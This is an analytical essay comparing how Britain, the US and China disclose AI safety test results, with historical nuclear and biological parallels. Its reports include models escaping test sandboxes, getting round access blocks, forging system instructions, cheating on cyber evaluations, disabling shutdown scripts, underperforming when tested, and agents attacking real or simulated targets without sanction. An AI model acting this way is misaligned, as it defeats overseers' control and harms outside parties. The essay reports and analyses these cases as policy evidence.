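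An American estimate also gives the British one some support. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind, which falls within AISI's range, though CAISI was rating the model's general performance and AISI only its cyber skills. When two governments with different interests reach similar figures, a rival has less reason to suspect either of inventing them. But the two governments are close partners who share methods, so they may also make similar errors.

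American companies also had uses for the British analysis. In his newsletter, *Import AI 465* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark took the wider gap on simulated networks as a sign that open-weight models can look strong and still be worse than closed ones at unfamiliar problems. That conclusion suits Anthropic, which sells closed models. Clark also passed on AISI's warning that defenders have only a short time to prepare, which is less helpful to anyone arguing that the Chinese are far behind.

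The K3 assessment has technical weaknesses that could explain much of what it leaves out. The testers published it four days before the model's weights were due to be released, so they lacked the unrestricted access that open-weight models normally allow. They said K3's hosting arrangements had limited them to a selection of tests. They based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone and gave it a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

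Ten attempts at the simulated network are also very few. A model that succeeds once in ten tries could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The best American models succeeded six and seven times out of ten in earlier tests, so they are very probably better, but these numbers don't show by how much.

The testers also stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. AISI had already found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears. It had also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which could make a score too high instead of too low.

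Irregular, a private testing company, separately tested K3 in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). It found that the best closed models still had a clear advantage on the hardest tasks, though K3 might be catching up on some long ones. Irregular has tested models for American AI companies, so it is not disinterested. Its results still make it more likely that the governments ranked K3 correctly, but they don't establish how large the gap is.

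### What Britain publishes about American models

The American government used to publish tests of American AI models. In late 2024 its AI safety institute and Britain's reported jointly on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. The American body has since become better known for its reports on Chinese models, while Britain has continued to publish results on American ones.

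Some of those results are alarming. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes test results that AISI published in May. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts on a corporate network and 3 of 10 on an industrial control system. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models exceeded that trend. AISI warned against treating any single benchmark as a precise measure and noted that the simulated networks lacked the defences of real ones.

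A rival might find such results useful. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to Reuters. But Chen did not need British tests to reach this conclusion, because Anthropic had already pointed to the danger when it announced Mythos in April. AISI gave outsiders a measurement from an organization that was not selling the model.

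The findings on GPT-6 Astra are a clearer example of what an ally can add. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. These attacks reach a target by compromising software or services it relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off.

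OpenAI compared the same two models more reassuringly, writing that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both statements can be true. Suppose a company tests ten situations. In one, violations rise from 5 to 30 per cent, and in the other nine they fall from 10 to 5. The average falls from 9.5 to 7.5 per cent, so the company can truthfully report an improvement and an outside tester can report a serious deterioration. A customer choosing between models may care most about the average, but a government worried about rare, severe accidents would want to know about the situation that got worse.

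AISI has also disclosed an incident that embarrassed Britain itself. During a routine test, agents with access to the live internet acted against real people and organisations. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the task's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber filters off, took the other 2. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

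OpenAI published its own account, which emphasises the instructions AISI gave the agents. AISI meant them to attack only the simulated network but had not told them explicitly how they could use the internet, and it had acknowledged that this might have contributed to what happened. An AI company has an obvious interest in mentioning the tester's mistake, as the tester does in mentioning the model's behaviour, so a foreign reader gets a fuller explanation from both accounts than from either alone.

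Britain sometimes publishes findings about American products that Washington does not, and its motives help to explain why. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026) argues that AISI's technical credibility is what Britain can contribute to governing AI. It also opposes Britain following any American ban on Chinese open-weight models, because the ban would hurt British firms that cannot afford the leading American ones. A government with these interests gains from being seen to test American and Chinese models fairly. It also helps that AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI and that no White House official can tell it to stop publishing.

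British independence is limited because AISI tests unreleased American models through voluntary arrangements with their developers, and a company that disliked a report could withhold its next model. Outsiders cannot tell whether this risk has ever led AISI to soften or drop a finding. British ministers also have voters to reassure. When AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, the UK government announced "huge strides" on safeguards, and acknowledged in the same sentence that testers could still get past them in every system.

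### An escape that AISI did not report

In August 2026 news spread that Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government test environment. The finding came from an American company, not the British government. Reuters' *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* attributes it to Frontier Security, which had run K3 in a test environment developed by AISI. AISI did not immediately comment, according to Bloomberg's *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*.

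The escape was also milder than the headlines implied. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* explains that a configuration error left a way out, which K3 used to look up the answer to its task online. Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, it did not break into anyone's systems. But K3 was already available to the public, whereas the American incidents involved unreleased models or models with deliberately weakened safeguards.

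By September, Reuters was reporting that K3 had bypassed an AISI testing sandbox, without mentioning Frontier Security. A Chinese official who read only the later article could reasonably mistake a security company's claim for the British government's view, and might suspect a British campaign against Chinese models. AISI's own publications contain no such accusation. Rivals who rely on press summaries can therefore misjudge a government's slant because of claims it never published.

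### Why these cases cannot measure the slant

A handful of reports can show how officials present a result, but they are weak evidence of whether those officials are biased. Suppose CAISI assesses five Chinese models and finds that each trails American ones. A biased office would always report this, and an honest one would do so 95 per cent of the time if American models really are ahead. A reader who initially thought bias and honesty equally likely should raise the chance of bias to only about 56 per cent after all five reports. A finding that hurts the publishing government is stronger evidence about bias, and the clearest example here is AISI's account of its own incident.

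CAISI has also published only a few of its more than 40 evaluations, and those few are probably unrepresentative. Even if every figure on DeepSeek and K3 is correct, a rival still doesn't know what CAISI found in the American models it tested in private.

Even the published results usually cannot be checked against a true value. A model's jailbreak rate depends on the technique, the requests and the filters. If a rival gets 60 per cent where CAISI got 94, that does not show that anyone lied unless all three were the same in both tests.

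K3 offered an unusually good chance to check the hurried assessment. AISI said in July that it would test the model on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public, which would have shown how far off that assessment was. By late October, AISI's blog listed no separate post with those results. Chinese researchers have the same weights and can run the public ExploitBench tests, but they would also need the American models, with safeguards disabled, to check the American results in the comparison.

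## What Chinese disclosures say at home and abroad

The Chinese regulator's public lists of AI services contain no test results. An American official who wants to know how China judges the dangers of AI therefore has to rely mainly on policy frameworks, speeches and research papers. These come from several organisations that address different audiences.

### Who speaks for China

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the main function of CnAISDA, the Chinese network of AI safety organisations, was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to have the structure to test advanced models itself. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. They said they had the government's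 support, which the study found credible, though the exact relationship was unclear. The study suggested that the government backed the network mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions.

No later study appears to contradict this, and the network's actions since then are consistent with it. In July 2025 it hosted a meeting at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Chinese institutions presented a set of safety commitments for companies. In his newsletter AI Under Heaven, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls the annual conference a "shopfront" for international audiences. The network left follow-up on the commitments to one of its members, the state research academy CAICT. Wang (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, reports that CAICT promised disclosure and test verification.

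Members also speak abroad in their own names. In April 2026, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University signed a statement on AI-driven attacks with foreign scientists in London. The statement warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level hacking methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

Foreign readers can find more measurements in the work of individual institutions. CAICT has run a safety benchmark since April 2024, and the newsletter ChinAI judged it the most regularly updated of three Chinese benchmarks. Its 2026 tests include ones for coding models, AI smartphones and security agents. Import AI reported that the Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models and reached conclusions similar to those of Western laboratories.

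### Three versions of a framework

The most authoritative Chinese text on AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the standards committee under the internet regulator (the CAC), has published a version every September since 2024. Each version covers loss of control, the danger that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system.

| Version | Loss of control | Other features |
|---|---|---|
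| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | Covers risks within AI systems and risks from their use |
| 2.0 (2025) | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Principles for grading risks; more on abuse of open-source models |
| 3.0 (2026) | Existing models have resisted shutdown, deceived testers and escaped from test environments | Separate sections on AI agents and robots; five risk levels |

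Reuters traced the wording on loss of control through the first two versions of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Version 3.0 (2026) presents as reported fact some behaviour that the committee had earlier described as a future possibility. Citing industry reports, it lists models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and models that broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores.

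The last example closely matches the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If TC260 had that case in mind, a disclosure by American companies entered Chinese state guidance within about two months. But the text names no company or country, so Chinese readers cannot tell from it whether any Chinese model has done the same.

None of the three versions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework is binding. In Hangzhou Net's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick when supervising companies. Companies that follow it may also gain customers' trust. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers version 2.0, similarly argued that annual updates keep the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) influential without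 new binding laws.

Other Chinese policies are starting to set firmer duties. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and two other government bodies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

Some of the framework is useful to China in its dispute with Washington. TC260 classes export controls by "certain countries" as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* points out that an appendix lists respect for national sovereignty and freedom from pressure to take sides among the criteria for trustworthy AI. TC260 also complains that companies alone design the safeguards of closed models and that outsiders can hardly audit them, a criticism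 that applies to the leading American models.

In the next sentence of the framework, TC260 writes that users can remove the safeguards of open-source models and that nobody can repair every copy once a fault appears. This admission is less convenient for China than the criticism of closed models, because Chinese companies promote open-weight models around the world. An American reader therefore has more reason to believe it.

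### One framework, several emphases

TC260 publishes the framework in Chinese and English, and the English headings of version 3.0 follow the Chinese ones closely, including the one on preventing loss of control. However, the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. TC260 translates it as "safety", whereas China Daily (2024) introduced version 1.0 as a framework on "artificial intelligence security". The choice of word affects whether foreign readers expect a text about accidents or about enemies, though the Chinese text deals with both.

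Officials and state media vary the emphasis more than the translators do. The official launch notice in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) describes who drafted version 3.0 and promises safe and controllable AI, but does not mention loss of control. A state television report for the home audience, republished as CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), does not mention it either and concentrates on compliance, grading risks and companies' responsibilities.

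A day after the document's release, the foreign ministry presented it differently, as evidence to readers abroad that China is a responsible partner. Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was answering questions about American researchers who had warned that AI could kill everyone. In ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026), he calls for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and for global governance led by the United Nations, and says no single country or company can solve the problem alone.

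Beijing also discusses catastrophe with domestic audiences. In 2025 a commentary in Chinese on the CAC's website said version 2.0 aimed to protect the long-term survival of humanity, as China Daily reported. On 30 September 2026 *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper for officials, carried an article by Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute under Beijing's city government. Zeng argued that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligent AI until they can guarantee control over it, and compared a possible disaster to Chernobyl. The milder television coverage may therefore reflect what producers think ordinary viewers need, since party officials were getting a much starker message.

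### What Chinese companies publish

In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety results from nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The firm examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, 31 of them (3.6 per cent) had a published safety result that a reader could match to the specific model. For nine (1.1 per cent), the result was available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813.

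The counting method makes the share look small. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that released one model in eight sizes and published tests of only the largest would score one out of eight, even if the other seven behaved almost identically. The total also includes 116 research models and goes back to 2021, before chatbots were widely used. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety.

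The count covers what companies publish, so it leaves out private tests and is weak evidence of what the Chinese state knows. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major releases, but their percentages would also fall under the same counting method if they released untested smaller versions.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. This finding is more informative than the percentage because it concerns the most powerful models and does not depend on how many sizes of each model a company releases.

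Companies' technical papers contain some frank admissions that a count of safety results can miss. Colville reviewed papers from 2026 for signs of agents misbehaving during training or tests. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek reported agents that used network access to look for answers outside the test. After being denied access to the code-sharing site GitHub, DeepSeek's model reached it by another route. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. In a September paper, Alibaba reported that its Qwen3.8 had tried to leave a test environment and that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was more prone to do so.

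None of these papers describes a model breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outside organisation, and Colville found no evidence of either from outside testers. The admissions are still evidence that Chinese companies publish some unflattering results. Engineers may include them because other researchers value the technical lesson, and few customers read that far.

### Reporting to the authorities

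Chinese companies tell their government more than they tell the public. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says developers must run a series of tests and submit the results to regulators. Most of this work concerns political and social content. In 2023, companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. Sheehan says the process has since become a burdensome form of registration.

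Under national measures issued in 2025, Chinese organisations must also report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but the measures don't require them to inform the public. American federal law has no general requirement for public disclosure either. In Colville's view, the two countries differ in the other ways news can emerge. The public first heard of the Hugging Face intrusion from Hugging Face, and OpenAI published its account later. If a Chinese AI agent attacked a Chinese company, the developer and the victim would both report to the authorities, and neither would have to say anything publicly.

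Foreign readers would therefore be more likely to hear about a Chinese incident if the victim was abroad. If they counted only the incidents they heard about, they would underestimate how often Chinese agents cause incidents and overestimate the share with victims abroad.

China also controls how researchers and companies disclose software vulnerabilities. Z.ai used to keep a public ledger of flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and said the ledger listed only flaws already public. It later removed the ledger from its website, where it now says that state vulnerability databases will publish future findings. Colville takes this as a sign that companies can disclose only as much as the government allows. He does not report an order to remove the ledger, so Z.ai may have acted on its own to avoid breaking the rules. Either way, foreigners lost a source they could have checked against the affected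 software.

### Explanations for the silence

Chinese officials describe a system that depends more on supervision than on publicity. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0 of the framework, told state television that China combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and inspections by regulators. The framework also recommends that regulators let companies try new products under controlled conditions and tolerate some mistakes. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, says Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently.

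This account deserves some weight because the 2023 delays show that the approval system could do real commercial harm, and because anyone can test an open-weight model without waiting for its developer to publish. But outsiders cannot see what the inspections find, so a rival cannot use the account to judge how safe the unreleased models are.

A less generous explanation is that China talks about safety to improve its standing abroad. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites the government's 2017 AI plan, which put international status ahead of security and economic growth among the benefits of AI. It also reports that Chinese chatbots easily gave out weapons instructions. Version 3.0 of the framework came out shortly before President Xi's September visit to Washington, but a version comes out every September, so the timing proves little. The *Study Times* article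 is better evidence against this explanation, since a campaign aimed only at foreigners would not need to alarm party officials.

Even sincere Chinese statements may not persuade Washington. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that American leaders will discount Chinese speeches as long as China's leading companies are less transparent than American ones. Its author thinks binding Chinese rules at least as strong as California's SB 53 law would be more convincing.

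Companies or officials may instead stay silent for fear of helping rivals. This could explain why state databases now handle Z.ai's findings, since details of an unfixed flaw would help an attacker. It doesn't explain well why results on open-weight models are missing, since a capable rival can test those models itself.

The remaining possibility is that companies have little to publish. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on visits to Chinese laboratories and officials, concluded that leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance duty, not a research priority. Some interviewees blamed American limits on chips, but Chinese companies have a motive to blame those limits because they want them lifted. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television that there are gaps in regular specialist testing of safeguards, contaminated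 training data and hidden backdoors, and that they urgently need to be filled. His remark is more believable because he was criticising his own side to a home audience, although his centre might also hope to gain funding from it.

Some companies do test their models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), Z.ai said that it had released the same version of its flagship model that went through its final safety evaluations. DeepSeek says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. In these statements, neither company says what the tests covered.

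SemiAnalysis's count does not show how much testing companies do. If companies tested half of the 857 releases and published 7.2 per cent of the results, they would have published results for 3.6 per cent of all releases. They would reach the same figure by testing only 4 per cent of releases and publishing 90 per cent of the results. In the first case, 48 per cent of the releases without a published result would have been tested privately, compared with fewer than 1 per cent in the second.

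The best-supported explanation is that Chinese companies report to the government, at least on political content and serious incidents. For dangerous capabilities, the public evidence does not show whether regulators receive thorough results or whether anyone has produced them. Several explanations could also be true at once. For example, vulnerability findings might be kept secret, while biological results might be missing for lack of testing.

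Better evidence could separate them.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance for foreigners | Strong promises abroad, with weak duties in the final agent standard | Regulators delay an important Chinese model on safety grounds |
| Reporting upward | Companies must submit dangerous-capability results before release | Submitted tests still cover mainly content |
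| Fear of helping rivals | Companies publish less about closed models than open ones | Disclosure is equally rare for both |
| Little testing | Published results come from tests run after launch | Published results come from tests run before launch |

Some of this evidence may already exist. SemiAnalysis recorded whether each model's weights were available, so it could compare disclosure for open and closed models. It also found 22 results that were published only after launch. If the tests are dated before launch, the companies held the results back. Later dates would suggest that the companies released the models before testing them. However, companies that publish results may test more than those that do not.

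The mandatory standard for agents will be a harder test of the government's intentions. A rule requiring companies to submit results on deception and escapes would extend their reporting to the government beyond political content. If regulators then delayed a leading model because of a bad result, that would be strong evidence that they take the danger seriously enough to accept a setback.

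## What earlier nuclear and biological reporting revealed to rivals

Outsiders can rarely compare a government's AI safety report with what its officials knew when they wrote it. Older reports on nuclear and biological dangers are easier to judge because archives, defectors and later inquiries have revealed much of what governments left out. The Soviet account of the Chernobyl accident omitted a fault that Soviet engineers had discovered three years earlier. The United States has published nuclear warhead counts that closely match outside estimates, but only when the administration in office chose to. Soviet declarations about biological research concealed a weapons programme.

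### The Soviet report on Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a turbine test. In August the Soviet government sent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a 382-page analysis and a 67-page summary before an experts' meeting in Vienna. The agency passed both to its 110 member governments. Moscow asked that nobody publish the report, but one of those governments gave the summary to the press, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Blame Rushed Testing at Chernobyl* (1986). Four days after the report came out, Stello told the American nuclear regulator's commissioners that the regulator had a quick translation (*Soviet Report on the Chernobyl Accident*, 1986).

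The report impressed many foreign experts. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) called it "very frank". Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation, was sometimes franker than the report. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Despite revealing Chernobyl hearings, nagging questions remain*, he said in an unscripted remark that Moscow had at first heard that the operators had the reactor under control.

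The USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986) blamed the staff in its main finding. It listed six dangerous violations and called an "extremely improbable combination" of broken rules the prime cause. But it also disclosed some of the reactor's design, acknowledging that when cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up and make still more steam. Experts who read the report before the meeting concluded that the design had made the accident harder to manage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*.

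The Soviet experts left out a second fault, in the rods meant to stop the reactor. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons, the particles that sustain the reaction. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel. Water absorbs neutrons better than graphite does, so the reaction there briefly grew stronger. Engineers had found this effect in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants and promised to change the rods, but never did. The IAEA's safety advisers concluded in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) that lowering the rods had probably been a decisive factor in the explosion.

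Foreigners worked out the fault from what the Soviet experts did publish. The Vienna documents described changes in the reactor's power, the positions of the rods and the flow of cooling water. Some analysts who put this information into their own models found it hard to reproduce the surge from steam alone, so they looked for another cause. Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest publicly that the rods had contributed, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. The published data came from sparse plant records and a Soviet computer model, but they were good enough to show that the Soviet explanation was incomplete.

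The Soviet report also contained a clue to a fault that its section on causes left out. Its list of planned repairs said that every rod would in future stay at least 1.2 metres inside the core, partly to stop the reaction growing in the lower part of the core as the rods came down. This detail was probably meant to convince foreign governments that the remaining reactors would be safe, but a reader who asked why the repair was necessary could have suspected the fault.

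### Claims that took longer to correct

The IAEA published its first assessment, the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), soon after the Vienna meeting. The agency's advisers, who had prepared the text jointly with the Soviet experts, found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not develop alternatives, although they warned that some details would probably prove wrong.

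Outsiders could test the physics of the Chernobyl accident with their own models, but they had no comparable way to test claims about which rules the staff had broken. The IAEA's advisers corrected several of those claims only in 1992, after two Soviet committees had re-examined the accident.

| What Soviet experts said in 1986 | What the advisers concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Staff broke the rules by leaving the emergency cooling system off | The chief engineer could authorise switching it off, and had; this did not affect the accident |
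| The rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, although there should have been one |
| Staff lost a safeguard by blocking an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Normal procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Staff ran all eight main pumps, some of them too fast | No document forbade running eight pumps, but the excessive flow did break the rules |
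| Staff left too few rods in the core | True, and more dangerous than the 1986 account suggested |

The advisers still thought that the operators had badly misjudged some decisions, especially their improvised changes to the test. But they now gave more weight to the reactor's design and to weak regulation across the Soviet nuclear industry.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, disputed part of the physics in the advisers' revision in Nuclear Engineering International. He had a personal reason to blame the design because he had supervised the test, but the advisers themselves said nobody knew for certain what had started the surge.

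### Whom the omissions served

Soviet officials were already emphasizing staff errors in private seven weeks before the Vienna meeting, when the country's leaders discussed the accident. In the excerpts published as the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session, July 3, 1986* (1986), Boris Shcherbina, who headed the government inquiry, spoke of "serious flaws" in the design but called the staff's mistakes the key cause. Efim Slavsky, whose ministry had built reactors of this type, defended the design and blamed the test. Legasov said that the reactor fell short of Soviet and international requirements and that its weak spot had been known for 15 years.

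The leaders therefore heard more about the design than those at the Vienna meeting did, but the inquiry ranked the causes in the same order for both. The excerpts do not mention the rods, so they do not show whether the leaders knew about that fault.

Blaming the staff suited officials who wanted to keep similar reactors running. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the Chernobyl reactor failed* reports that the delegation said in Vienna it hoped to restart two of Chernobyl's other units before the end of the year. Better discipline and modest repairs might be enough to prevent another accident if careless operators had caused this one, but Soviet citizens and neighbouring countries had a much stronger case for shutting the reactors down if the emergency rods could make a surge worse.

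The Soviet emphasis on human error also suited many Western readers. Nuclear Engineering International recounts that Western nuclear professionals repeated it, while also stressing how different their own reactors were. They too had a worried public to reassure. A rival's experts are a weaker check on a report if they also want its conclusion to be true.

The Los Angeles Times noticed that the summary also left out fallout beyond Soviet borders, and that its figure of 50 million curies apparently covered only Soviet territory. Neighbouring governments might have used a Soviet admission to demand compensation. But the omission concealed very little, because those governments could measure the fallout themselves, and Swedish instruments had detected it before Moscow announced the accident.

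Foreign readers in 1986 could easily guess that Soviet officials wanted to protect their reactors. They could correct for that bias by blaming the design somewhat more, but this would not have led them to examine the rods. The report's frankness on other subjects may even have made them less likely to do so.

### American warhead counts

Even for a single figure such as a warhead count, readers have to know which warheads it includes and whether the government will publish the next one. In 2010 the Obama administration released the full history of the American stockpile. Officials used it to show that the United States was honouring the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency*. Since then, the government has stopped and resumed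 disclosure twice.

| Announcement or refusal | Stockpile figure |
|---|---|
| March 2018, first Trump administration | 3,822 warheads in September 2017 |
| 2019 and 2020, first Trump administration | Refused |
| October 2021, Biden administration | 3,750 in September 2020 |
| 2023 and February 2024, Biden administration | Refused |
| July 2024, Biden administration | 3,748 in September 2023 |

The NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, again cited commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it resumed publishing warhead numbers in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* argues that disclosure also gives rivals less reason to assume a secret build-up and lets voters judge nuclear policy. This is an advocate's argument, because the federation has campaigned for disclosure since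 the 1940s.

The refusals had a diplomatic drawback. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size* that the administration was criticising China's nuclear secrecy at the same time. It made a similar complaint about President Biden in *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home*.

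Rivals probably learned little from the totals beyond what they could have estimated themselves. When the Obama administration released an official figure of just over 5,100 warheads, the federation's researchers had estimated it to within 13. In 2024 their estimate was 3,708, about 1 per cent below the official count. They did worse on retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, estimating 1,336 when the official data implied about 2,000. Their good estimates relied partly on figures the government had published earlier, so they do not show how well outsiders would do without any official figures.

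The figures the United States had withheld showed no large build-up, so a rival that inferred one from American silence would have been wrong. The stockpile grew by 20 warheads between September 2018 and September 2019, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency*, which suggests that a new low-yield warhead may explain the rise. But over the three years to September 2020, the total fell by 72.

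Russia received much more detail than the public did. Under the New START treaty, each country inspected the other's nuclear forces and notified it of changes. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 328 inspections and 25,017 notifications by the two countries together. The public mainly saw totals twice a year, the last of which put American deployed warheads at 1,419 in March 2023. That figure used an artificial rule that counted each bomber as carrying one warhead.

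Russian officials could therefore compare American statements with what their own inspectors had seen, which made those statements closer to indices than to signals. That ended in stages, as Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Each American administration also decides whether to disclose the size of the stockpile. The researchers estimate the 2026 stockpile at about 3,700 warheads, but the latest official count they cite is for September 2023.

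### Why Britain and France stopped publishing some figures

Until 2021, Britain said it had no more than 225 warheads and planned to cut that ceiling to 180. It also said no more than 120 were operational and each missile submarine carried at most 40 warheads and 8 missiles, according to RUSI's *Going Ballistic*. In March 2021 the government raised the overall ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing the other figures.

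The UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* gave a reason aimed at rivals, saying that ambiguity "complicates the calculations of potential aggressors". Suppose an attacker believes it can destroy all but one British submarine and shoot down 45 warheads. It may risk an attack if it knows the remaining submarine carries at most 40, but it has more reason to hold back if the number could be 60. According to the Arms Control Association, Ben Wallace, the defence minister, said Britain was responding to what "the Russians and others" had been doing.

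Secrecy also affects what voters know. BASIC, a British research group, argues that the government can now change its policy without publicity. Officials may have had both Moscow and Parliament in mind when they withheld the figure, and we cannot tell from its absence which mattered more to them.

Even Britain's earlier openness could mislead. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that Britain apparently never made the planned reduction to 180 warheads. A foreign analyst who treated that target as a forecast would have expected a smaller arsenal than Britain kept. The current ceiling is also a poor guide to the actual number, since a government with 225 warheads could publish the same ceiling as one with 260.

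France followed in March 2026. *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in warheads and said France would no longer give figures for its arsenal. CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* compares this with the British decision and says France wants to make its adversaries less certain. Rivals can be fairly confident about the direction of change in both countries, because each government announced a higher limit or a larger arsenal when it withdrew the detail.

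### Biological weapons declarations

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975, promise not to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but no inspectorate checks that they comply. Since 1987 they have exchanged yearly declarations covering high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories and past weapons work. Fewer than half of the members took part each year until the early 2020s. The United States and Britain make their declarations public, while Russia and China have generally let only other members read theirs.

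The Soviet Union took part from the beginning while secretly running a huge biological weapons programme. Western governments learned the most about it from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted in a 1992 declaration that offensive work had continued until that year. American officials have since complained repeatedly that Russia's declarations do not show what became of the programme.

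Soviet officials also gave a detailed but false account of an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. They blamed contaminated meat, and Soviet doctors presented medical evidence for this in the United States in 1988. Some American scientists, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, found the explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk and found that most victims had been, on the same day, in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory. As with Chernobyl, experts accepted a technical account they could not fully check, and local evidence later contradicted it.

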